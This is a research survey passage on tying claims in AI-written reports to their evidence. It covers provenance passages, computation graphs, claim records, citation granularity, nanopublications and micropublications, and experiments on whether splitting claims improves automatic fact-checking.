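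A simple way to tie a claim to its evidence is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tested this with three models by giving each one only the sentences it had named and asking the question again. On average across five sets of documents, the answer stayed the same in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. These models are now roughly two years old, so current ones may do better.

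Their own program, BLIP, turns that test into a definition. Write L(T, Q) for the answer that model L gives to question Q about text T. A passage P taken from T counts as provenance if

L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q).

A passage is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Deleting sentences one at a time can find such a passage, but on papers of about 9,000 tokens (word fragments) this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the original question.

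BLIP is faster because it selects whole blocks of text before it removes individual sentences. It divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer, and adds blocks until the model gives the original answer. Then it deletes sentences from those blocks, first one, then two, then four, as long as the model still gives that answer. The final passages contained about 3% to 12% of the text on average, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. The model always gives the same answer from these passages, because BLIP tests each one before returning it.

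However, a passage that reproduces an answer may not prove it. If the model misread the file, BLIP will find a passage that leads the model to the same mistake. A passage can also produce the right answer for a bad reason. For instance, when a user asks for a paper's year of publication, BLIP may return a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. And if the user asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is a minimal passage. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for looking up, filtering and combining facts. In two sets of table questions where they knew the correct rows, BLIP returned exactly those rows at least 96% of the time.

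BLIP would work poorly on the Riverton conclusion. A model asked whether the lanes made cycling safer might answer yes from the injury figures alone. BLIP would then delete the bridge count, because removing it doesn't change the answer. A search for the smallest sufficient passage tends to discard evidence like this, which rules out other explanations.

### Tying a number to the code that computed it

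When a claim rests on a calculation, software can automatically record much of the link between the claim and its evidence. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that analyses data by writing Python code and keeps a graph of how it produced each result. The Riverton figures can illustrate the graph's three kinds of connection.

Suppose the agent loads the injury register, stores the two yearly totals as variables, and computes the percentage fall as a third. The software inspects the code and compares the variables before and after each step. It then records that the percentage fall depends on the two totals, which depend on the register. It does this without relying on the model to report the dependencies correctly.

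The agent turns the result into a statement with a command called "bind", which attaches a sentence to a variable. Under its instructions, the agent must not type the number into the sentence, so the 20 in "Cycling injuries fell by 20%" has to come from the variable. Another command, "infer", derives a new claim from existing ones and stores the reason for the step. At the end, the agent selects the claims that make up its answer. The software traces the connections back from those claims and discards everything that did not contribute to them.

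A reader who doubts the answer can then see whether the weak point is a calculation, a description or an inference. But "bind" guarantees only that the number came from the data. The agent could attach the sentence "Cycling deaths fell by 20%" to the same variable, and the software would accept it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such mismatches for a later judge or auditor to notice. The software also does not guarantee that an inference is sound. The agent learned to avoid unsound inferences during training, when a language model scored each one and penalised those that did not follow from their premises.

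Jin and colleagues split each answer into atomic claims and calculated the share that a judge could recover from the evidence the agent left behind, which they call the Grounding Rate. VeriGraph, which uses a small model with 8 billion parameters, reached 87.6%. The best rival, an ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached 78.5%, about 9 points lower. The paper's text gives a lead of 14 points over the "strongest" rival, but this refers to Claude Opus 4.5, which was strongest at answering questions. The measure probably suits VeriGraph because its graph already consists of claims, while an ordinary agent leaves a transcript.

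VeriGraph's answers were about as good as the Claude agent's, scoring 73.7 overall to the agent's 73.2. It did worse on the tasks closest to report writing, scoring 3.3 for content, compared with 4.5 to 4.8 for models that simply read the files and wrote prose. Jin and colleagues attribute this to judges who prefer flowing text to a list of claims.

A high grounding score can accompany a poor answer, as one of their experiments shows. They trained a version of the model on single steps but never on complete analyses. Its Grounding Rate rose to 95.0%, but its overall score fell to 37.8. Nearly every claim in its output had a link, but the output mostly failed to answer the question.

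### Storing observations as records

Nobody can repeat an observation such as the Riverton bridge count, so checking it depends on the record. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record, outside the text of the report. The proposal is meant for agents that run physical experiments as well as code.

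Current tools log what an agent did: every prompt, every call to a tool, and how long each took. A log like this can contain hundreds of events and still not identify which measurement supports which sentence. Under the proposal, a claim from the Riverton report might have this record:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge counter in Riverton showed 1,300 cyclists on the first Tuesday of June 2025. |
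| Evidence reference | The counter's data file for June 2025, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Evidence binding | The row for 3 June, the daily total, the value 1,300 |
| Verification result | Supported, with the name and version of the checker and the date |

The evidence reference identifies the file, and the binding specifies which value the agent read from it. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so if anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches. Possible verdicts include supported, unsupported, contradicted and in need of human review.

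Yin and colleagues give the example of a draft paper that contains a score of 87.4. One program extracts the claim from the draft and links it to the table of results. Another reads 84.7 in the table and stores a failed verification with both values. A reviewer can then ask for every claim that failed a check or has no evidence, without reading the whole log. ScientistOne's verifier would miss this error, because it accepts numbers within 5% and these two differ by about 3%.

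Nobody may overwrite a record. If Riverton's engineers later discover that the counter counted each bicycle twice, they add a new verification result that contradicts the claim and leave the old one in place. A hospital could withhold its private injury records, but the log would still show that they exist, so a reviewer could tell withheld evidence from missing evidence.

The benefit is clearest when a claim depends on several physical steps. Yin and colleagues cite an automated laboratory whose claims to have made new materials were later disputed and led to a correction. A claim that a material is new rests on a sample, an X-ray measurement of it, a comparison with a database of known materials, and a rule for what counts as new. If the record links to each of these, a critic can determine which one failed. But a record can accurately preserve a bad rule, and a fingerprint proves only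 that a file hasn't changed, not that the instrument worked.

This proposal has not yet been tested. Yin and colleagues suggest giving reviewers machine-written papers with and without the records and timing how long they take to find unsupported claims. They think the hardest open question is how finely to divide the material, since an agent that recorded every scratch file would overwhelm the reviewer again.

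### How much text should a link cite?

Links to documents raise the same problem of size, because a link can point to a long passage or a single sentence. A link to a single sentence leaves the reader less text to search, so many systems and tests require one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested whether language models cite well when they must cite single sentences.

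In one experiment, four models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters answered 585 questions about long documents. Each document was split into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited chunk numbers as they wrote their answers. The models always saw the whole document, so only the position of the cuts changed. This produced 60,976 statements. A language model judged what share of the cited chunks was relevant (precision) and whether the cited chunks together supported the statement (recall). These two measures were combined into an F1 score.

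Larger chunks would have an unfair advantage if they simply let the model cite more text. Two chunks of eight sentences contain 16 sentences, while two chunks of one sentence contain only two. So Wang and colleagues calculated the volume of text behind each statement:

cited sentences = number of cited chunks × sentences per chunk

The researchers then compared statements only if they cited a similar number of sentences, using bands such as 8 to 15 or 16 to 31. They excluded statements with no citations and those that cited too few or too many sentences to compare, which left 47,297. In the 16-to-31 band, the 70-billion-parameter model cited an average of 19.1 sentences per statement with two-sentence chunks and 18.2 with eight-sentence chunks.

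In 16 comparisons, covering four models and four bands, the smallest available chunk was never the best, and chunks of four or eight sentences were best in 12. For example, when the 70-billion-parameter model cited 8 to 15 sentences, its F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. Moving each model from single sentences to its best chunk size hardly affected the correctness of its answers, which changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

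Wang and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of chunk size. Models usually find the right part of a document but often miss the exact sentence, which a larger chunk is more likely to include. A sentence may also depend on its neighbours. In one case, a model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named Alberic III, when the relationship in question appeared in the surrounding sentences. Very large chunks, however, surround the evidence with irrelevant text, and the models begin to overlook evidence that they found with smaller chunks.

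Part of the gain may come from the scoring, however. A chunk counts as relevant if any of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and two of them fully support the statement. As eight separate chunks, they have a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40%. As a single chunk, they score 100% on both. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not depend on where the text is divided, and that it dropped at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This drop is good evidence that chunks can be too large, but weaker evidence that four-sentence chunks are better than single sentences, because low precision is the main reason that small chunks score badly.

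The best chunk size also depends on the task. For the 70-billion-parameter model, four-sentence chunks worked best for questions that combine facts from different places, and 16-sentence chunks worked best for summaries of government reports. When the researchers chose one size for each task using half of the questions, F1 on the other half was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. The models wrote their answers and citations in one pass, so the experiment can't show whether small chunks disturbed the reasoning or only the citing. It also can't show whether a model used the evidence it cited or attached it afterwards.

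These results don't measure how quickly a person can check a claim. In the band of 8 to 15 sentences, the models cited about nine separate sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of them were relevant. The case for short citations assumes one well-chosen sentence, but here a reader would have to find all nine in the document and then discard most of them. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while with chunks of 16 or more sentences they spent their effort finding the relevant part.

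Eight people who tried BLIP rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search, but they found some passages too short to be conclusive and others long enough to be hard to read. One short passage named a man as the "involved officer" without making clear whether he had used force. The participants suggested highlighting the key sentences within longer passages, and Lin and colleagues propose letting readers lengthen or shorten the passage themselves.

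## What do nanopublications show about claims published one by one?

Long before AI agents wrote reports, some biologists and computer scientists began publishing scientific claims one at a time, in small files called nanopublications. Each nanopublication contains one assertion, its provenance (where it came from), and its publication details. Some research agents keep claim records with similar contents, but nanopublications are public and anyone can cite them.

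### A Riverton claim as a nanopublication

Suppose the Riverton council wants to publish the claim that the town had 40 cycling injuries in 2025. The nanopublication would have three main parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assertion | Count A is a yearly total. Count A covers cycling injuries. Count A is for Riverton. Count A is for 2025. Count A has the value 40. |
| Provenance | The assertion comes from the Riverton injury register. A program produced it by counting the register's entries for 2025. |
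| Publication information | The council's reporting agent created this nanopublication on 12 January 2026. The licence allows free reuse. The agent's signature and public key are attached. |

The assertion consists of five triples. In the file, most of their subjects, relations and objects are web addresses instead of words, so the address for "Riverton" identifies one particular town. The triples in each part form a named graph, a set of linked statements with its own name, so the provenance can refer to the whole assertion at once. A small fourth graph, the head, connects the other three.

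The nanopublication's permanent identifier is a web address that contains a hash of its entire contents, so anyone who has the original address can detect a change from 40 to 30. To show who published the file, the agent signs it with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. If the council later finds a mistake, it publishes a second nanopublication that retracts or replaces the first, which remains available.

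Keeping provenance separate from publication information helps when a claim has a long history. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hairy woodpecker that ate a bark beetle in a conifer woodland in December 1962. A paper reported the study in 1985, an ecologist's data collection from 2017 includes it, and a program turned the entry into a nanopublication in 2018. With a single date field, a reader couldn't tell which event the date referred to.

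### From the Concept Web Alliance to today's network

Mons and Velterop proposed nanopublications in *Nano-Publication in the e-science era* (2009), using the example "malaria is transmitted by mosquitoes". They wanted computers to be able to combine findings scattered across millions of papers, and researchers to get credit for contributions as short as one statement. In *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010), Groth, Gibson and Velterop turned the proposal into a formal model for the Concept Web Alliance, a group that promoted shared identifiers for scientific concepts. According to W3C's *HCLSIG/SWANSIOC/Nanopublications-Subtask*, the model defines a statement as a triple with its own identifier, and a nanopublication as a set of annotations about the same statement.

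A network of servers followed, and by 2018 it had 15 servers in nine countries storing nanopublications and copying them from one another. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes the second generation of this network, which accepts only signed nanopublications. The main purpose throughout has been to make claims easy to find, combine and attribute. The format's designers did not start from the separate task of helping someone check the conclusion of a long report.

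### How software agents sign, and what trust means

Software agents can publish in the network under their own names. *How can nanopublications be created and authenticated automatically?* (2026), a help page from Nanodash, a web tool for creating nanopublications, explains how. The agent gets its own identifier and key pair. An introduction nanopublication then declares that the public key belongs to the agent and names the agent's owner. This lets a reader trace anything the agent signs to the person or organisation responsible for it.

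When the agent submits a nanopublication, the server checks the hash, the signature, and whether the agent has any publishing quota left. The quota depends on a trust score. The server calculates the scores by starting with a list of trusted accounts that share a fixed budget of trust. Each account keeps 10% of the trust it receives and divides the rest equally among the agents it endorses. For example, an account that receives 0.06 and endorses three agents keeps 0.006 and passes 0.018 to each of them. Someone who creates a thousand fake accounts that endorse one another can't increase the total. The 2026 paper proves this mathematically, but leaves tests against real attackers to future work.

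The score measures how strongly the community vouches for a publisher, and the server doesn't check whether the assertion is true. According to *Are nanopublications peer reviewed?*, a help page from Knowledge Pixels, a company that develops the network, nobody approves a nanopublication before it appears. Reviewers can later endorse or dispute it by publishing another nanopublication. So the council's agent could publish the false claim that Riverton had 4 cycling injuries in 2025, with a valid signature, a matching hash and a correct pointer to the injury register. To find the mistake, a reader would have to follow the provenance to the register and check the number.

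### Who publishes and who reads

The first network grew large, but few people contributed to it. Kuhn and colleagues counted 10,803,231 nanopublications in 2018 but found only 41 distinct creator identifiers, some of which belonged to software tools. About 94% of the nanopublications were bulk exports from three biomedical databases: neXtProt, DisGeNET and the Human Protein Atlas.

The total also counts many facts more than once. Four successive releases of DisGeNET, a database that links genes to diseases, make up 45% of it. The latest of the four has 1,469,541 nanopublications but covers only 561,119 gene-disease links, presumably because several sources reported the same link.

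In May 2026, a public server of the newer network held 79,672 nanopublications signed by 616 agents. This total can't be compared with the earlier one because the newer network excludes unsigned nanopublications. But production is still concentrated. One bot signed about 41% of the nanopublications that the 2026 paper could attribute, and the top ten agents signed about 87%. The bot seems to belong to a questionnaire tool that records research groups' decisions about managing their data. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, 2026) lists such decisions among the format's uses, but they are not scientific findings.

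Overhead may be one reason for the slow uptake. The average nanopublication in 2018 had 35 triples, and fewer than six belonged to the assertion. Kuhn, Willighagen and colleagues (2017) write in *Reliable Granular References to Changing Linked Data* that the growth in the number of triples probably hindered adoption.

There is much less evidence about readers. The 2018 paper mentions that several research groups had started using a dataset of drug interactions and suggested improvements, and that other researchers had used it to benchmark database software. In the 2026 paper's test, the network answered about 6,900 queries per second, but the queries came from simulated clients. Neither paper gives the number of people who read nanopublications. No published study seems to have measured whether the format helps readers check claims faster or more accurately.

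### Which claims fit into triples

Triples work well for simple relations between things that already have standard names. Pensoft's *FAIRer knowledge with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal* announces templates for statements such as "wolves occur in forest habitats" and "a grass snake was observed to eat a tree frog". Riverton's injury count can also be written as triples, though it takes five.

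Most conclusions in research papers are harder to express. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, point out that authors almost always hedge or qualify them. One of their examples is the claim that the drug rapamycin can slow or block Alzheimer's disease in a mouse model by inhibiting a particular protein. Writing this as a nanopublication takes several layers of statements about other statements, although the claim is not especially complicated.

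The Riverton conclusion has a different problem. "The lanes made cycling safer" fits into a single triple, but the triple contains no reason to believe it. The council could list the report's other claims in the provenance, since one nanopublication can derive from others. That would record which claims the conclusion depends on, but not why they are enough to establish it.

It also wouldn't guarantee that correcting a claim updates the conclusion based on it. If the council retracts the bridge count, the server marks it as invalid. When someone retracts an endorsement, the network recalculates the trust scores that depended on it, but the 2026 paper describes no similar step for conclusions that depend on a retracted claim.

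Mons and Velterop, who support the format, answer the complaint that triples are too simple by arguing that authors can attach any number of conditions to a triple, such as a species or a type of tissue. They argue that this makes the format suitable for virtually every insight in the exact sciences.

Assertions that are hard to write as triples can also be written in English, as AIDA sentences. *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions* (Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025) expands the acronym as Atomic, Independent, Declarative and Absolute. The 2018 network included 156,026 of these sentences, which a program had generated from a database of gene functions. But "absolute" means that the sentence leaves out words such as "probably", so the writer has to record any uncertainty elsewhere. Giachelle and colleagues chose not to use AIDA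 sentences because they wanted machine-readable assertions.

Kuhn goes further and says that nanopublications can describe anything, including opinions and reviews. The format allows this. For example, the Nanodash help page on software agents is a nanopublication whose assertion contains two paragraphs of ordinary prose. The hash and signature protect this prose as well as they would a triple. But the two paragraphs make many claims, so anyone who wants to check or cite one of them has to split the text first. Richer assertions can express more, but they lose some of the atomicity that made the format attractive.

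Mons and Velterop published their proposal as a full paper. They explain that it is a plea, "not a set of nano-publications", and that a plea relies more on verbal reasoning than research results usually do. Much of a business or research report is also verbal reasoning.

### Micropublications

Clark and colleagues propose a larger unit, the micropublication, which can include the argument for a claim. The smallest micropublication is a statement and the name of whoever made it. A full one has a main claim and everything its author offers in support, such as other statements, data, and the methods that produced the data. It can also include objections.

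They use malaria to explain why this is needed. "Mosquitoes transmit malaria" works as a bare statement today because nobody disputes it. In the late nineteenth century it was an open question, and a scientist would have needed evidence to believe it. They also cite an analysis of over 300 papers on a neuromuscular disorder, which found that reviews in reputable journals presented claims as facts when the chain of citations led to no evidence. A record that links each claim to the exact claim it cites, and eventually to data, would expose such a chain.

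In a Riverton micropublication, the main claim would be that the lanes made cycling safer. The fall in injuries and the bridge count would support it. The injury register would support the claim about injuries, the counter's data file would support the bridge count, and a description of how the counter works would support the data. A critic could add that injuries fell just as much in neighbouring towns without new lanes. If the critic instead challenged the counter's accuracy, under the model this would also indirectly challenge the conclusion.

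This records the structure of the argument but leaves out part of the reasoning. The model uses the same relation, "supports", for the steps from data to a count and from the count to a conclusion. Clark and colleagues considered a separate category for warrants but decided against it, because what one paper uses as a warrant is another paper's backing. An author can state the warrant as another supporting statement, but the model doesn't require it. A reader would therefore see that the bridge count supports the conclusion, but might not see the assumption that one Tuesday represents a year.

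Recording claims this way also takes work. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that authors have little incentive to formalise their claims, so the model accepts ordinary sentences and makes formal versions optional. AI agents could reduce this work by filling in the structure as they write, but the record would be only as good as the agent's account of its own argument.

### Claims with evidence for and against

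A nanopublication normally traces an assertion to one source. Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications* (2025), add an optional fifth graph that lists the sentences for and against an assertion and gives an estimated probability that it is true. They used it to publish 197,511 assertions about how the expression of particular genes relates to particular cancers. A program called CORE had extracted these from the scientific literature. Of these, 41,339 have a label warning of contrasting evidence. The researchers left out about 33,600 others because those had too little evidence.

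Menotti and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge which assertions to trust. Three models estimated the probability that each of 45,649 assertions was true, all of which had passed CORE's own reliability checks. Each model was given the assertion with up to 15 supporting and 15 conflicting sentences. The researchers then examined the estimates for 200 assertions by hand, and accepted 76% of those from Llama 3.1, 75% from DeepSeek V3 and 58% from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini had given exactly 0.85 to 51% of all the assertions. The researchers conclude that language models are not yet suitable substitutes for human annotators, but the three models are now old and current ones may well do better.

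The labels from this test are easy to misread. The researchers combined the three estimates into one score, but their formula can't produce a score above 0.70. An assertion that all three models rated at 0.95 gets only 0.66, which makes it look doubtful. They also counted a model as trusting an assertion only if its estimate was in roughly the top quarter of that model's estimates. As a result, 74% of the assertions counted as trusted by no model, and that share would have been about the same even if every assertion were true.

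The underlying sentences are more useful than the scores, as the paper's main example shows. It concerns the assertion that the gene ANP32A suppresses tumours in pancreatic cancer. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini both gave this a probability of 0.1, while Llama 3.1 gave it 0.8 or slightly higher, and the researchers agreed with Llama's score. CORE lists three sentences for the assertion and one against. But according to the sentence listed against it, the gene's expression inhibits the growth of pancreatic cancer cells, which is what a tumour suppressor does, and also makes the cells resistant to a drug. The drug resistance may be why CORE counted the sentence as conflicting. Readers can't notice this problem from the three-to-one count alone, but they can find it within a minute or so by reading the four sentences.

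## Does splitting a report make automatic checking more accurate?

Software usually checks a long report with a method called decompose-then-verify. It splits the text into claims, finds evidence for each one, judges each claim against its evidence, and combines the verdicts. The alternative is to give the checker a whole sentence and ask for one verdict. Splitting takes more computing, so it is worth doing mainly if it makes the verdicts more accurate.

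### Combining the verdicts

If the wrong lane length is the only error in the coarse split of the Riverton report, the overall verdict depends on how the program combines the seven results.

| Rule | How it works | Result for Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The text passes only if every claim passes | Fails |
| Average | The score is the share of claims that pass | 86% |
| Majority | The text gets the verdict that most claims get | Passes |

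Conjunction requires every claim to be supported, so it suits a single sentence that makes several statements. An average, such as FActScore, suits a long text, where one error should not fail the whole text. Under a majority vote, a text can pass despite an error that splitting exposed. None of the three rules tests whether the claims justify the conclusion, which the next section covers.

### Why splitting could help or hurt

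Splitting could help because true statements can mask a false one. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small checking programs, gives an example from an interview summary. One sentence says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the airlines' point about weather and disagrees only about labour. Three of the sentence's four parts are therefore right, and a checker that judges the sentence as a whole may accept it. If the checker is given "Experts disagree that weather is beyond the airlines' control" as a separate claim, it has to look for that disagreement.

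But splitting can also distort a claim or strip away its context, and each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *a* of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one of *k* true claims is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If *a* is 5%, a completely true report would fail the conjunction rule 30% of the time when split into 7 claims, as in the coarse Riverton split, and 64% of the time when split into 20, as in the fine one.

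### Whole claims against split claims

Several experiments have checked the same claims both whole and split. *MiniCheck* used ten existing datasets, which mostly pair machine-written sentences with the documents they should agree with. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) used rumours from Twitter and two sets of fact-checked claims. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) used claims about numbers, and *CREDENCE* used five public fact-checking datasets. The table gives some of the main results. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. The F1 scores are averages over the possible verdicts.

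| Experiment | Measure | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck*: GPT-4 as checker | Balanced accuracy | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| *MiniCheck*: the paper's own best checker | Balanced accuracy | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Akhter: rumours, each part with its own evidence and correct verdict | F1 | 56.4 | 62.7 |
| Akhter: rumours, each part with its own evidence only | F1 | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| Akhter: claims on many topics, all evidence repeated for each part | F1 | 75.5 | 68.8 |
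| Chungkham: claims about numbers | F1 | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| *CREDENCE*: Wikipedia claims | Accuracy | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| *CREDENCE*: scientific claims | Accuracy | 54.1 | 79.9 |
| *CREDENCE*: COVID-19 claims, split with FActScore's prompt | Accuracy | 69.1 | 49.4 |

The *MiniCheck* result came first and was surprising at the time because most checking systems split sentences by default. Besides GPT-4, the paper tested seven smaller checkers, and splitting changed their scores by −3.3 to +1.2 points. Most sentences split into two to four facts, so splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four. The paper recommended against splitting until it clearly improved accuracy, but said a search engine may still need small claims to find the right documents. Splitting can also show a reader which part of a sentence failed the check, which may be worth the extra cost even if accuracy stays the same.

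Their own checker may have had little to gain from splitting because of how they had trained it. The training data paired claims with artificial documents, some of which were missing one sentence needed to support one fact in the claim. The checker therefore had to learn to consider every fact in a sentence, which is what splitting is meant to make a checker do.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, weighed the gains from splitting against the noise it adds. According to Akhter and colleagues, the paper found that the outcome depends on how the splitting is done and how evidence is found for each part.

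Akhter and colleagues then tested the role of evidence directly. They split 399 complex claims posted during five breaking news events into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators labelled each subclaim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that settled it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false.

F1 rose by 6 points when the model saw each subclaim with its own evidence and correct label, but a real system does not have the correct labels. Without them, the matched evidence gave a slightly lower score than leaving the claim whole. When the model predicted the labels itself, it scored 59.6, compared with 56.4 for whole claims, but the runs varied by several points and people had still chosen the evidence. When the full set of evidence followed every subclaim instead, predicted labels lowered the score to 43.4.

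In the two sets of fact-checked claims, nobody had marked evidence for each part, so Akhter and colleagues could only repeat all the evidence with every part. The score fell by 7 points on one set and by 1 point on the other, though the 1-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance. These results count against splitting claims and repeating all the evidence, but they can't show whether matched evidence would have helped on these sets.

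Akhter and colleagues also argue that a cautious subclaim checker does less damage than a less cautious one. They compared Qwen, which answered "unverified" for 16% of subclaims, with a smaller program that did so for 35%. The smaller program was clearly worse at judging subclaims, but with matched evidence the final scores were about the same. However, it recognised only 4% of the false subclaims, so this kind of caution would be of little use for finding errors.

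Chungkham and colleagues had a model reason about each numerical claim ten times, and a second model chose the most convincing attempt. Adding yes/no sub-questions lowered F1 by 1.4 points. F1 fell most on claims whose correct verdict was "conflicting", from 40.3 to 35.2. When the researchers instead used the most common of the ten verdicts, the sub-questions made almost no difference. They found that some sub-questions drew the model towards side issues. They also think that ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, so splitting adds little.

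*CREDENCE* has the most favourable results, with splitting improving accuracy on all five datasets. Three of the gains were small (0.2, 1.1 and 2.1 points), but accuracy rose by 15.9 points on political claims and 25.8 points on scientific ones. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, split the claims and checked them. When it used FActScore's prompt to split them instead, accuracy was lower than for whole claims on three of the five datasets. That prompt produced more fragments and sometimes lost details, such as the "1,000" in "1,000 years".

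The paper illustrates the 25.8-point gain with two sentences about a gene variant, which are identical except that the variant is "delaying" the degeneration of certain nerve cells in one and "causing" it in the other. The checker accepted both sentences when they were whole. After splitting, it accepted two of the three parts of the false sentence and rejected the part about degeneration. The paper describes the rule for combining these verdicts as a majority vote in one place, and in another as a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole sentence. Only the second rule fits the example, because a majority vote would still pass the false sentence.

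Some of the 25.8-point gain probably comes from a weak starting point and a stricter rule. The strict rule makes rejection more likely, and 124 of the 188 scientific claims were false. Rejecting every claim would have scored 66%, well above the 54.1% for whole claims. Only 12% of the scientific claims use a conjunction to join separate assertions, which also makes it hard to attribute the gain to unmasking alone.

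### What reconciles the results

Splitting seems to help when it makes the checker search separately for evidence on a part of the claim it would otherwise neglect, or just pay attention to that part. A checker that already considers every part has less to gain, and the splitter's mistakes can still mislead it. This would explain why splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy in 2024 but greatly improved a small model's on dense scientific claims. It also fits the results on numerical claims, where ten attempts at reasoning had already produced much of the improvement.

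Accuracy also depends on the size of the pieces, and the best size differs between checkers. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims containing known numbers of facts and measured how confident several small checkers were about them. One checker was most confident about claims with two facts, so splitting those further lowered its confidence. They then trained a program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split again, rewarding it when the checker's confidence rose. Confidence closely tracked accuracy, which was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing splitting prompts. That comparison is between ways of splitting, so it doesn't show that splitting beats leaving the claim whole. *CREDENCE* reports that a splitter trained by Magomere and colleagues raised F1 by up to 6.24 points, but that result has the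 same limitation.

Differences of about a point mean little in these experiments because the human labels contain mistakes. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examined the cases where its checker disagreed with the labels in SciFact, the set of scientific claims that *CREDENCE* also used. Excluding disagreements caused by faulty or unclear labels raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%.

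### Checking long research reports

Most of the experiments above used single claims or short texts. Sentences in a research report are harder to check because the evidence may be spread across several papers, and checking one claim can take an expert hours. Huang and colleagues first tested whether experts could check such sentences reliably. They recruited doctoral-level specialists, each with a first-author paper in their field. The specialists proposed research questions, received machine-written reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

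Of the 143 hidden test claims, 23 were sound and 120 were real sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualifier. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They mislabelled 56 claims and only 23 were sound, so most of their mistakes must have been errors they missed.

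The specialists did much better as auditors. In each of three further rounds, they saw a checking agent's verdict and reasoning wherever it disagreed with the current label, and decided which case was stronger. The agents got better each time, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict, and were misled by a wrong one on 2.8%. They never corrected a mistake that the agent shared, so the improvement seems to come from the agents' evidence and not just from a second look.

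The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, takes each whole sentence together with the full report, because Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid errors from imperfect splitting. A sentence fails if any part of it is doubtful or wrong, so the conjunction rule still applies without splitting. The checker is an agent that searches for documents, summarises them, and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget.

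DeepFact-Eval correctly judged 83.4% of 621 claims from 15 reports. Four older pipelines, most of which split the text and match the pieces against search snippets, scored between 52.5% and 58.5% with the same underlying model. General research agents that the team adapted for checking scored about 69%. These results don't isolate the effect of splitting, because DeepFact-Eval also reads far more of each document. The labels may also favor DeepFact-Eval, since two versions of it were the agents in the last two auditing rounds and so helped to shape them.

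DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that grouping improved results when they checked claims against sources that the report had already cited. Judging claims one at a time gave an F1 of 87.3, and judging them in groups of 20 gave 91.6 at about a quarter of the cost. The results probably differ because DeepFact-Eval has to find its evidence, and grouped claims have to share the same searches, whereas in *DEER* the documents are already there. So even after a program has split a report into claims, it may do better to judge them together.

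### What checkers find in agents' reports

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic checking on a larger scale, to 100 reports from each of nine commercial research agents, collected between August and November 2025. A checking agent extracted both cited and uncited statements about things like numbers, dates and events, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown.

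The share of right statements ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus, and the share of wrong ones ranged from 4% to 15%. In all nine systems, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones. An average report from Google's Gemini, for example, had 87 checkable statements, of which 67 were right, 4 were wrong and 16 were unknown. Newer agents may well do better.

The checker itself is a weak point, agreeing with human experts on only 73% of 80 statements. Another expert, helped by an AI model, reviewed 20 of the disagreements and judged the checker right in 70% of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the reviewer used the same kind of technology as the checker.

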